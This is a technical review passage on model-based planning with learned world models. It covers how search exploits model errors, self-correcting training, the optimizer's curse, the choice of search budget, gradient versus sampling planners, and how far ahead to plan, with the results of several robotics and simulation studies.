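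*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) demonstrated this difference in a small video game called Shooter. A spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot gives a reward of -1, and each hit gives 10, or 20 if the bullet strikes the column containing the target's bullseye. The bullseyes move from side to side, and the model receives only the current image, so it can't tell which way a bullseye is moving. It can predict everything else perfectly.

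This limitation matters even though the ship can earn plenty without hitting bullseyes, because a wrongly placed bullseye produces an image that never occurs in the game. The model wasn't trained on such images, so its errors grow with each prediction, and after a few steps the predicted targets tend to disappear. This happened with the model that had the lowest possible one-step error. Another model made the same errors on real images but gave sensible predictions from faulty ones, and its targets stayed in place.

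Talvitie's method trains the model to recover in this way:

1. Start the model and the real environment in the same state and apply the same actions to both.
2. Let the model continue from its own predicted states, including the wrong ones.
3. At each step, train it to turn its own predicted state into the environment's actual next state.

Lutter and colleagues' multi-step training is closely related, because it also compares predictions the model makes from its own outputs with recorded states.

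Talvitie derived bounds that explain why this should help a planner. Let T be the number of steps, M the largest possible reward per step and γ the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Write e_t for the chance that the model misses the next state when it starts from the real state at step t, and h_t for the same chance when it starts from its own predicted state. The error in the predicted total reward is then at most

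2M Σ γᵗ h_t,

and the usual one-step measure gives a looser limit,

2M Σ (γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) e_t,

where both sums run from t = 1 to T − 1. The second formula charges each error for all the remaining steps, as if the model could never recover. The first charges for an error only as long as it lasts. The comparison holds if the environment is deterministic and the actions don't depend on the state along the way, which is true of the fixed sequences that CEM samples.

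In a random environment, the method can penalise even a perfect model. If the environment and the model each flip a fair coin, the environment's coin may land on heads and the model's on tails. Training would then push the model to turn tails into heads, although it had made no mistake.

Training on long imagined sequences can also make a model worse. If targets have wrongly disappeared from the model's image but are still there in the game, the model learns that targets can appear out of nowhere. Its later predictions then get worse, and those predictions become the next training inputs. In Shooter, this feedback made performance collapse when one model handled every step and the training sequences grew long, even though the model was capable of perfect predictions. Keeping the sequences short or training a separate model for each step avoided the collapse. Talvitie's method produced a good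 policy with moving bullseyes, where standard training failed, but standard training did better when the bullseyes were stationary and a model could predict them perfectly.

### A reward for states that cannot occur

Training can reduce the number of impossible states in a plan, but the planner still has to score those that remain. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) asked what reward these states should receive.

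In this version of Shooter the bullseyes stay still, but the model predicts each pixel from a patch too small to show both the target and the bullet underneath it. When a bullet hits, the model predicts a malformed explosion that the game never displays. A reward function written by someone who knows the rules would be correct for every state the game can reach, but it would return zero here because the prediction contains none of the game's real explosions. The planner would then fail, because firing would appear to carry a penalty of 1 and bring no reward.

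No recording of real states and rewards can settle what the malformed explosion is worth. Talvitie's answer is to run the model and the game in parallel, as before, and train the reward function to give the model's imagined state z the reward that the game gave in its real state s. The error in the predicted total reward is then at most

Σ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|,

where R is the real reward, R̂ is the learned one and E is the average over the parallel runs. The formula has no separate term for the accuracy of the imagined state. An image that looks wrong does no harm if it receives the right reward.

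With this training, the planner did about as well as one with a perfect model, even though the images were still faulty. The planner failed with the supposedly perfect reward function and did poorly with one trained only on real states. The same difficulty affects goal-image planners, whose predictors can output latent states that no real image would produce. Talvitie's solution ties the reward function to one model's mistakes, so a new model needs a new reward function. It also protects a planner only to the extent that the parallel runs contain the kinds of faulty states the search will find. Talvitie generated those runs with random actions, and a stronger search may reach faulty states that the runs don't contain.

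### Training on what the planner tries

More recent methods try to cover those other states, either by executing the actions the planner chooses or by deliberately making the training inputs difficult. Agrawal and colleagues tested both on DINO-WM, hoping to improve the gradient planner, whose plans had low predicted costs but high true costs.

In online world modelling, the planner produces an action sequence, a simulator executes it, and the model trains on the states that actually followed. The model thus receives the correct outcome for plans that may have exploited it. Adversarial world modelling needs neither a simulator nor a planner during training. It takes a recorded latent state z and action a, and looks for small changes δ that increase the prediction error as much as possible. The model then trains to reduce that error:

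minimise over θ the average of max over δ ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²,

where f_θ is the predictor and z′ is the encoding of the recorded next frame. In practice, a single gradient step finds the approximate worst change, which keeps the cost low.

The success rates below are percentages of 50 problems per task, so each problem counts for two percentage points. The planners in these tests replanned up to ten times.

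| Task | Gradient planner, original model | Gradient planner, online training | Gradient planner, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Two-jointed arm | 42 | Not tested | 76 | 66 |

Online training improved only the maze results and did not reduce the difference between predicted and true cost. Agrawal and colleagues infer that a lack of data on the planner's states may not be the main cause of the problem. Their plots of the predicted cost around a plan show that adversarial training removed many of the small dips where gradient descent gets stuck, while online training had almost no effect. The adversarially trained model also had a smaller difference between predicted and true cost.

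The explanation is plausible, but another of their tests complicates it. On Wall, success did not vary consistently with the size of the changes, which ranged upward from zero. At size zero, adversarial training is just further ordinary training on the old recordings, which may account for some of the gain on Wall. Large changes to the latent state lowered success. This makes sense because the method keeps the recorded outcome as the target, even though a different state and action would lead somewhere else. If the changes are large, the model learns to ignore differences that matter.

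The results are also for a gradient planner, which benefits directly from a smoother cost, so they don't establish that adversarial training would make the model safer for a long CEM search.

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) had more success with the planner's own failures. Their planner, RP1, is a neural network that revises a plan eight times. At each revision it receives the current plan, a learned estimate of how far the predicted final state is from the goal, and the gradient of that estimate. It uses 9 model predictions of a whole plan per decision, compared with 9,000 for their CEM baseline. RP1 learns to revise plans by practising inside a frozen world model, so it can also learn to exploit the model's errors.

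In some failed attempts at a task in which a robot arm has to pick up and place a cube, the gripper missed the cube, but LeWM had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. A better search could not have fixed this, since the plan was already excellent according to the model. The researchers therefore ran RP1 in the simulator, recorded 3,600 episodes, and trained LeWM further on an equal mix of these episodes and the original expert data. They then retrained the planner on the corrected model.

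Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another latent world model, PLDM. Many cubes start close enough to their goals that doing nothing scores 56.0% on this test, so the change in failures is a better guide to the effect. Failures fell by about a third with LeWM and by more than half with PLDM. False predictions of a successful grasp became much less common in LeWM but did not disappear. Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds and kept the better one for each model. The second round did not improve on the first for LeWM but clearly did for PLDM. They could not say when exploitation would return.

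It isn't clear why training on executed plans worked here and mostly failed for Agrawal and colleagues. The studies used different planners, tasks and mixtures of data. One possibility is that recordings of missed grasps directly contradict the model's false predictions of success, whereas the gradient planner's trouble came largely from the shape of the cost around each plan. An experiment that used both methods on the same task could test this.

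### Correcting a model without executing its plans

Executing bad plans does little harm in a simulator, but it can be expensive or dangerous elsewhere. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people pairs of sequences generated by the world model and asking which is more physically realistic. People can judge this even if they can't demonstrate the task, for example by noticing that an object passes through a wall.

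The method adapts a standard way of learning rewards from human preferences, but uses the answers to train the world model itself. It first adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the transitions in a sequence σ:

ℓ(σ) = Σ log p_θ(s′ | s, a).

It then treats the probability that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ as 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))) and adjusts the model to fit the answers. This makes realistic transitions more probable under the model and unrealistic ones less probable.

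The wording of the question can change which imagined trajectory people prefer. Suppose one agent reaches its goal in three steps by going through a wall, while another takes seven steps to go around it. People asked which agent did the task better may choose the first, which would reinforce the model's error, but people asked which trajectory is more realistic should choose the second.

A preference carries much less information than a recorded transition. In a test of learning small puzzle environments from scratch, the method needed around a million preferences to match 1,000 recorded transitions. A program with access to the correct answer supplied the labels, so they contained none of the mistakes people would make. RENEW reduces the number of labels it needs by starting the imagined sequences in states where several copies of the model disagree.

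With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in a 10-by-10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of labels from randomly chosen starting states raised it to 93.2%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved a trained model, but random selection made it worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random selection can overwrite predictions that were already correct.

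These results measure the model's prediction accuracy and its uncertainty, not how well a planner performs with it. Lambert and colleagues and Lutter and colleagues found that prediction accuracy does not reliably predict planning performance. The imagined sequences also used random actions instead of actions chosen by a planner. RENEW repaired many errors that a planner could exploit, but showing that it reduces exploitation would require measuring a planner's true costs. Applying the method to a model like LeWM would require a way to turn its latent states into something a person can judge.

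### Avoiding uncertain predictions or acting on them

The usual response to limited data is to penalise plans for which the model is uncertain or to keep plans close to recorded behaviour. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that this gives up some of the main benefits of a world model, such as finding solutions that nobody recorded. The plan that slides the whole tray of cups into the crate might be among the first to be rejected.

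The opposite policy is optimism, in which the planner tries plans with promising but uncertain predicted outcomes and updates the model from each result before planning again. The robot either finds a better plan or gets a counterexample that helps correct the model where its error was misleading the planner.

Trying some uncertain plans can reveal good plans that the model underrates. A planner tends to choose plans that the model overrates, and their failure exposes the error, but it gets no new evidence about underrated plans because it doesn't try them. For example, if a ship's model assigns no reward to explosions, firing has no predicted benefit. A planner that avoids uncertain plans can also miss the evidence needed to correct its model. Talvitie's training procedure addresses this by also starting some runs from states that a good policy would visit, but it assumes someone can supply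 those states.

The argument for caution is that a robot loses time when it gets a counterexample by acting on a wrong prediction. In a made-up example, a delivery robot has a known route that takes 12 seconds. Its model predicts that a shortcut takes 8 seconds, but there is only a one-in-four chance that this is right. Otherwise the robot meets a locked door and loses 6 seconds before taking the known route. If the robot has only one delivery to make, trying the shortcut takes 15.5 seconds on average, so it should take the known route.

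If the robot has n deliveries to make and remembers what it found, one attempt has an expected benefit of ¼ × 4 × n seconds and an expected cost of ¾ × 6 seconds. The attempt is worthwhile when n is at least 5. More generally, if p is the chance that the prediction is right, s is the saving each time and c is the cost of a failed attempt, trying it pays when

n·p·s > (1 − p)·c.

If the failed attempt also breaks something worth 1,000 seconds of the robot's time, the risk is justified only if the robot will make more than 750 deliveries. This calculation assumes that the robot can learn from one failure and that the door is either always locked or always unlocked. If the model's prediction changes only after hundreds of examples, the robot incurs the loss hundreds of times.

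Acting is therefore most practical in a simulator, or on a robot whose tasks repeat and whose failures do little harm and can be reversed. A missed grasp is usually such a failure, because the cube is still on the table. Collecting enough attempts can still be slow. If each of Sommer and Schilling's 3,600 episodes took one minute on a physical arm, a round of correction would take 60 hours. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and kept driving. Where even one such failure is unacceptable, engineers have to rely on caution, simulation or judgements of imagined outcomes.

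Learning from failure also requires the failure to appear in the data. If a robot sweeps the cups onto the floor outside the camera's view, the next image shows the empty table that the model predicted. Further training on that episode will make the model more confident in the plan.

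## Choosing how hard to search

Even with a well-trained model, an engineer has to decide how many plans the search should compare. A larger search is more likely to find a good plan, but also more likely to find one that the model overrates. Which effect dominates depends on where the model makes its large errors.

### Why the winner disappoints

A plan's value is its cost with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Even if the model's overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average for any plan picked in advance, the plan with the highest predicted value will tend to turn out worse than predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for people who rank options by estimated value.

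*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Write v for predicted values and μ for true ones. Let k be the plan with the highest predicted value and b the plan with the highest true value. Then

μ_k − v_k ≤ μ_k − v_b ≤ μ_b − v_b.

The first step holds because v_k is at least as high as v_b, and the second because μ_b is at least as high as μ_k. The last difference averages zero because b depends only on the true values. The winner's surprise, μ_k − v_k, therefore averages at most zero, and less than zero whenever the planner might pick the wrong plan.

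If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. Disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put the average at 0.54 when the separation is one standard deviation and at 0.07 when it is three. Their original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of one because of a mistake in the simulation, so the effect fades more slowly than they first reported.

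A planner compares far more than three options, and their true values vary. Assume the true values are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and each prediction adds an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation e.

1. The predicted values then have standard deviation √(s² + e²).
2. Let m be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of N predicted values averages m√(s² + e²).
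3. Among plans with a given predicted value, error accounts on average for the fraction e²/(s² + e²) of it, and true value for the rest.
4. The winner's expected error is therefore m·e²/√(s² + e²), and its expected true value is m·s²/√(s² + e²).

Both quantities grow with m, so more search increases the disappointment but also improves the executed plan. If s and e are both 1, the winner of 3 plans has, on average, a predicted value of 1.2 and a true value of 0.6. For 300 plans the figures are 4.1 and 2.0, and for 9,000 plans they are 5.4 and 2.7. An engineer who cares only about the result should search as long as time allows, but should not trust the predicted value.

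The overrating also grows slowly. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that when the winner is chosen from N candidates by noisy test scores, its expected error is at most e√(2 ln N). The errors don't have to be independent, but large ones must be about as rare as in a Gaussian distribution. Going from 300 plans to 9,000 raises the limit by about a quarter. With test scores, the overrating can be corrected by measuring the winner again, because the new measurement has fresh noise. Planners mostly lack this remedy, since a deterministic world model repeats the same wrong prediction each time it evaluates a plan.

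### When more search makes the plan worse

The true value can fall only if the errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose a search draws N familiar plans, which resemble the recordings, and N unfamiliar ones. The familiar plans have a mean true value of 0 and the unfamiliar ones a mean of −3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors average zero on both kinds of plan, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on familiar plans and 3 on unfamiliar ones.

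The formulas above apply within each group, with the group's mean added. Predicted values have a standard deviation of √1.04 (about 1.02) among familiar plans and √10 (about 3.16) among unfamiliar ones. The table gives the averages for the best-scoring plan in each group.

| N | m | Familiar winner, predicted | Familiar winner, true | Unfamiliar winner, predicted | Unfamiliar winner, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
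| 3 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | −2.5 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.5 | −2.4 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 6.1 | −2.1 |

With 3 plans from each group, the best-scoring familiar plan outscores the best-scoring unfamiliar one on average, but an unfamiliar plan still wins about three searches in ten. With 300 from each group, an unfamiliar plan almost always wins, so the planner executes a plan worth −2.1 and rejects one worth 2.8. Averaged over all searches, the value of the executed plan rises from about −0.4 with 1 plan from each group to −0.1 with 3, then falls to −0.5 with 10 and −2.1 with 300.

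The decline also depends on unfamiliar plans having a lower mean value. If they were as good on average as familiar ones, the executed plan would be worth about 0.9 at N = 300, up from 0.2 at N = 1. Searching would still help, but it would miss most of the possible gain. A lower mean is plausible when the recordings show competent behaviour, because most other action sequences don't reach the goal. The calculation also assumes Gaussian values, independent errors and equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar plans. If the search rarely drew unfamiliar plans, the decline would start at a larger N. CEM samples are not independent, because each round samples near the best plans from the previous round.

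*Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) proves a related result for options measured with different amounts of noise. In some cases, choosing the option with the highest measurement yields only a small multiple of the reward from a random option.

If the designer knew the means and spreads, the planner could correct for them by shrinking each predicted value towards its group's mean. It would multiply the distance from the mean by 1/1.04 for familiar plans and 1/10 for unfamiliar ones. At N = 300, the familiar winner would then score 2.8 and the unfamiliar winner −2.1, so the planner would choose correctly. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that such shrinkage removes the average disappointment and never lowers the average value of the choice, provided the assumed distributions are right. But a shortage of data on unfamiliar plans also makes it hard to know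 how large the errors on them are.

A second model can help the engineer estimate how well the chosen plan will work, though it does not improve the choice. If the second model's errors are independent of the first model's and average zero, its prediction for the chosen plan is correct on average, because the search did not select for its errors. Two models trained on the same recordings will probably share many errors, though, which makes the second model's prediction less reliable.

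### What happened when searches grew

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, compared a small and a large CEM search on two released models, DINO-WM and a relative called JEPA-WM. The small search scored 320 sequences and the large one 9,000. They also executed every sequence from the last round of each search, in 144 episodes per task. These are the success rates, in percent, for JEPA-WM without replanning:

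| Task | Search | Executed plan | Top-scored candidate | Random candidate from the last round | Any candidate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 61.8 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 90.3 |
| PointMaze | Large | 77.1 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 91.7 |
| Push-T | Small | 12.5 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 26.4 |
| Push-T | Large | 67.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 68.8 |
| Wall | Small | 27.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 36.1 |
| Wall | Large | 73.6 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 84.0 |

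The larger search helped on all three tasks. By its last round, however, picking the top-scored candidate worked no better than picking one at random on two of the tasks. In earlier rounds, the score had steered the search towards plans that mostly succeed, and the remaining candidates were too similar for it to rank well.

Zhang and Li also measured how much of the remaining misranking came from the predictor. They used a scale on which 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means picking at random. In the last round of the small search, JEPA-WM scored 0.61 on PointMaze. When they replaced the predicted final state with the encoding of the state each candidate actually reached, the score fell to 0.06. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. A perfect predictor would therefore have fixed most of the bad choices on PointMaze but few on Push-T, where latent distance was itself a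 poor way to rank the outcomes.

*Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) also found large gains from more samples. In one test, MPPI's success rate rose from 13.3% with one sample to 94.7% with 256. Every doubling raised it, though the gains shrank towards the end.

Other results are mixed. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) gave two samplers, MPPI and CEM, 128 times as many sequences on tasks with safety limits. On PointGoal1, MPPI's return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, but CEM's fell from 0.98 to 0.94. CEM's violation rate also rose from 0.18 to 0.26, while MPPI's barely changed. On PointGoal2, both samplers' returns rose with little change in violations. The declines that Tian and colleagues reported, mentioned earlier, also came from longer CEM searches.

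*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) traced two failures of a learned planner that improves a plan through repeated updates. In one, the task succeeded after four updates, when the plan's cost was 19.7, but failed after eight, when the cost was 10.3. With another version of the model in the same scene, the task succeeded after four or eight updates, at a cost of 21.7, and failed after twelve, at a cost of 7.5. Two cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, and the paper lists other possible causes besides prediction errors, including a misleading distance measure and later decisions in the same episode.

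*World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a planner falls short. Search error occurs when the search misses a plan that the model would score higher. Ranking error occurs when the model gives a higher score to a plan that is worse in reality. More computation can reduce only search error. This fits the opposite results, because the small search on Push-T seldom reached a good plan, whereas a planner that already finds plans with very good predicted scores can improve mostly by reducing ranking error.

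The right search budget can't be calculated in advance because the model's error on untried plans is unknown. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) chooses the budget using a set of development episodes. It compares different budgets on the same episodes and counts how many episodes change from failure to success, change from success to failure, or stay the same. For CEM, it fixes the number of sequences at 300 per round and varies the number of rounds, up to the usual total of 9,000 sequences. The chosen budget is reliable only if the development episodes resemble the robot's later tasks.

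### Gradients against samples

How hard a search is depends on the method as well as the number of plans or updates, because a gradient planner makes much more progress with each plan it tries. Suppose a plan has 25 actions with two numbers each, or 50 numbers in all. Over a short distance on which the cost changes steadily, the best of 300 random steps reduces the predicted cost only about 40% as much as a single gradient step of the same length. That percentage falls as plans get longer or robots get more joints.

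The reduction may come from the wrong place. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of a plan a as C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a), where ε is the model's optimism. The direction in which gradient descent moves the plan is then

−∇C_pred = −∇C_true + ∇ε.

The first term improves the plan and the second makes the model more optimistic about it. A gradient planner follows their sum.

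Even a small error can have a steep gradient. A ripple in the error that is only 0.01 high and repeats every 0.006 units of action has a slope that reaches about 10, which overwhelms a true slope of 1. For two plans far apart, the same ripple changes the difference in predicted cost by at most 0.02. This hardly affects a sampler that compares those plans, but a gradient planner may get stuck in the nearest dip.

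Agrawal and colleagues hypothesize two causes for the gap between predicted and true cost. One is this roughness, which traps a search near where it started. The other is that gradient descent moves a plan smoothly and far into latent states outside the training distribution, where errors can be large. Their adversarial training smooths the cost surface, which mainly addresses the first cause. Smoothing also widens the basin around a good plan, but a wide, smooth slope towards a false prediction would still mislead the planner. It might also mislead a sampler, since a wide error is easier to hit by chance.

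The contrast between the two kinds of search predates these models. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an adversarial attack on the planner's own model, and argued that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors. In one demonstration, they used gradients to plan valve settings for a simulated chemical reactor. The plan changed the valves abruptly, and when they applied it, the pressure exceeded its 300-kilopascal limit, although the model had predicted a different course.

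They then compared CEM with Adam, a standard gradient method, on half cheetah. The model was an ensemble of networks trained for 300 episodes. CEM reached an average return of 10,955, while Adam failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. With a penalty on unfamiliar trajectories, both reached nearly 13,000. On cart-pole, where an action is a single number and the model was already good, neither method noticeably exploited the model's errors.

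Sampling gives some protection against model errors because CEM begins with ordinary random actions and can't exploit an error until it samples a plan that the model overrates. Refitting then weakens this protection. If the model overrates several similar plans in one round, they enter the best few, and the next round draws more plans like them. CEM becomes less likely to sample good plans elsewhere, even if the model would have scored them correctly.

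Cai and colleagues measured this effect on simulated walking and running tasks. They started two CEM searches from the same 256 sequences. The first refitted its distribution to the 32 sequences with the best model scores, and the second to the 32 that did best when executed in the simulator. Both then continued for three more rounds using only the model's scores. In all 12 combinations of task and training run, the second search ended with a plan of lower true cost. Correcting the ranking in one early round was therefore enough to improve the final plan, though a real planner would have to execute the candidates to make that correction.

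A planner can also mix the two methods. Cai and colleagues copied the eight best candidates in each CEM round, moved the copies two short steps along the gradient and returned them to the pool. Across 52 trained models, they compared this with using the same amount of computation to draw more samples. The gradient steps added an average of 67.8 points of return on ten models for which an earlier test had shown large improvements in predicted cost, and 0.2 on the other 42. The largest gains came on a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog, whose plans have the most numbers to choose. But the earlier test failed to predict how 24 new models would rank by gain, so engineers can't yet use it to decide when to add gradient steps.

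Agrawal and colleagues found a similar benefit in planning human body poses from head-mounted video, where each action consists of 48 numbers. At the longest horizon, CEM did worse on this task than gradient search, even without adversarial training, so protection from model errors helps little if the sampler cannot find a decent plan.

Computing time also varies. With the adversarially trained model, Agrawal and colleagues' gradient search took only a tenth of CEM's time. *When More Planning Hurts* found the reverse on its 16 tasks, where CEM took 0.7 seconds per task and gradient search with Adam took 6.6. CEM solved 7 tasks and Adam solved 5, too few to say which plans better.

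### Ranking proposals instead of optimising them

CriticJEPA removes most of the optimisation by taking plans from a separate network trained on recordings and using the world model mainly to choose among those plans. Liu and colleagues developed it on H-JEPA, a planner whose upper levels choose subgoals and whose lowest level chooses actions to reach them. H-JEPA normally runs up to 90 gradient steps at each level.

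They first checked what those steps achieved in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. At 720 points during planning, they saved the simulator's state, executed the current plan and compared the predicted distance to the subgoal with the true distance. The first 10 steps reduced the true error from 25.3 to 23.0. After 30 steps it was 22.8, and after 90 it was 23.4. The predicted error fell throughout, and the gap between the predicted and true errors nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

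Next they tested whether the model could at least rank plans. At each of 300 saved states, they executed eight plans from each of three sources. Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Correlation of predicted and true error | Model picks the best of eight | True error of its pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
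| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The same model ranked recorded and proposed plans usefully but could not rank plans optimised against its own predictions. This may be partly a selection effect. Each of the eight optimised plans was already the best found in its own search, so their predicted costs were probably all low and close together, as with the candidates in Zhang and Li's last rounds. The optimism column is harder to dismiss because it compares predictions directly with outcomes.

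A short derivation shows what ranking requires. Suppose the model picks plan a although b is truly the best in the pool. Then C_pred(a) ≤ C_pred(b), and substituting C_true − ε on both sides gives

C_true(a) − C_true(b) ≤ ε(a) − ε(b).

The loss from picking the wrong plan is at most how much more the model overrates that plan than the best one, so overrating every plan equally does no harm. The pool still has to contain a good plan. The recorded actions were the easiest to rank, but the best pick among them did worst in reality, because they were matched to the robot's current state without regard to its goal.

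Planning with CriticJEPA works as follows.

1. Before planning, a network learns to generate actions from recordings. It receives a starting state and the state the recorded actions actually reached, and learns to produce those actions. No rewards are necessary.
2. At each level, the network receives the current state and the goal and proposes a set of plans.
3. Optionally, a few gradient steps improve every proposal. A penalty, 0.1 times the mean squared change in its actions, keeps each plan near the original.
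4. The world model predicts the result of every plan and selects the one with the lowest cost, without counting that penalty.
5. At an upper level, the first predicted state of the winning plan becomes the subgoal for the level below. At the lowest level, the robot executes the first part of the winning plan and then replans.

The next table shows the AntMaze results, averaged over three world models. The new tasks are 50 start-goal pairs that Liu and colleagues generated after developing the method. Computation is in trillions of arithmetic operations per episode.

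| Planner | Success, standard tasks | Success, new tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA with gradient search | 67.6% | 74.7% | 131.0 |
| One proposal, no ranking | 44.7% | 45.3% | 0.25 |
| Ranking a small pool | 68.7% | 78.7% | 0.36 |
| Ranking a large pool | 78.7% | 87.3% | 1.62 |
| Five gradient steps, then ranking | 89.1% | 92.0% | 5.11 |

Comparing more proposals and optimising a little both helped, but optimising further did not. In a separate test on one model, success was 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two, 91.3% with ten and 90.7% with twenty. The world model's weights were the same throughout, so the change came from the search alone. Making H-JEPA's own starting pool five times as large at the lowest level barely changed its success rate, which was 70% compared with 72% before.

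On other tasks the ranking mattered less. In a cube-moving task, one unranked proposal succeeded every time, while H-JEPA succeeded about half the time. The network had evidently learned the whole task from the recordings, so the world model could not improve the result. In the two-level version of this task, five gradient steps lowered success from 100% to 92%. On two-level Push-T, success rose from 43.3% with H-JEPA to 52.0% with ranking and 57.3% with both ranking and gradient steps.

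All of these tests are in simulation, and the starting point was a gradient planner, so they don't show that proposals would beat a well-tuned CEM search. The method also loses some of the benefit of searching, because its network learns to propose action sequences like those in the recordings. A plan such as sweeping up rubbish with a water bottle might never enter the pool, and Liu and colleagues did not test for such plans. A proposal network can also learn any bad habits in the recordings, and these will rank highly if they score well on the objective.

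### Searching futures written by a language model

Some software agents use a language model as the world model. The state is text, such as a summary of a web page, and an action is something like a click. The language model writes a description of what the click would change.

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a common pattern in which the agent proposes several actions, the model predicts the immediate result of each, and a scoring rule selects one. In a system called WMA, the model describes only what each action would change, and a value function scores the descriptions. WMA performed competitively with agents that use tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions, and cost much less to run. SimuRA scores higher-level actions using text summaries of their predicted results, and did better at web browsing than an agent that planned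 without simulating results. Neither comparison shows the effect of a larger search.

*GATS* (2026) varied the search budget of a tree-search agent on synthetic puzzles with branching paths, dead ends and limited resources. Success rose until the budget reached 10 and then levelled off, with no reported harm from larger budgets. GATS uses a layered world model, so this result may not carry over to a search that relies only on a language model's predictions. A budget of 10 is also far smaller than the 9,000 plans in a CEM search, and rare errors may not show up at that scale.

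A language model proposes actions that resemble what people usually do, which limits the pool much as CriticJEPA's network does. Unlike in CriticJEPA, the same model may both propose the actions and predict their results. If it mistakes another button for the one that submits a form, it may propose clicking that button and also predict that the click will work. Adding more proposals from the same model would then add more plans with the same error.

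## Setting how far ahead to plan

A designer can also restrain a search by shortening its horizon. Some planners, including DINO-WM's, stop predicting after a fixed number of steps. Others multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps if γ is 0.9 and 100 steps if γ is 0.99.

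A shorter planning horizon saves computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that it can also lead to better behaviour when the model is learned from little data. With a perfect model, saving computing time would be the only reason to shorten the horizon.

### Fewer policies that could win

Their explanation is overfitting. In ordinary machine learning, a flexible model trained on few examples fits chance patterns in those examples and then does badly on new ones. Something similar happens when a planner picks the policy that gets the most reward in a learned model. The more policies that could score highest, the more likely it is that the chosen policy did so because of a chance pattern in the data.

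Jiang and colleagues proved that the discount factor, γ, controls how many policies could be optimal. They fixed the rewards and counted the policies that would be best under at least one possible transition model. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so exactly one policy can be optimal (barring ties), whatever the transition model. Raising γ adds policies to this set without removing any. With γ close to 1, a problem with 10 states and 2 actions has at least 256 potentially optimal policies out of 1,024, provided that some states offer higher rewards than others.

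Let h be the planner's effective horizon and h_eval the longer one by which the designer judges the result. With probability at least 1 − p, the planner's policy falls short of the best one by at most

R·(h_eval − h) + 2R·h²·√(ln(2SAN/p) / (2n)),

where R is the largest reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of policies that could win, and n is the number of recorded samples for each state and action. The first term covers the later rewards that the planner neglects, and it shrinks as h grows. The second covers the model's errors. It grows with h and shrinks as data accumulate, so the best horizon is often an intermediate one that lengthens with more data.

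Jiang and colleagues tested planning discounts on 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and 2 actions. They learned models using 5 to 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each, planned with various discounts, and judged the results with a discount of 0.99. On average, the best planning discount rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99.

The formula is a poor guide to choosing the discount. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) applied it to the same kind of problem in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It gave a discount of 0 below 50,000 samples and the full horizon above 900,000, but in their experiments intermediate discounts did best with at most 500 recorded steps.

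Jiang and colleagues got better results with cross-validation. They split the data into three parts, planned with a model learned from two of them, and tested the policy in a model learned from the third. This came close to the best fixed discount at every data size. They warn that a model learned from a small test set can make short-sighted policies look better than they are, because it is less random than the real environment.

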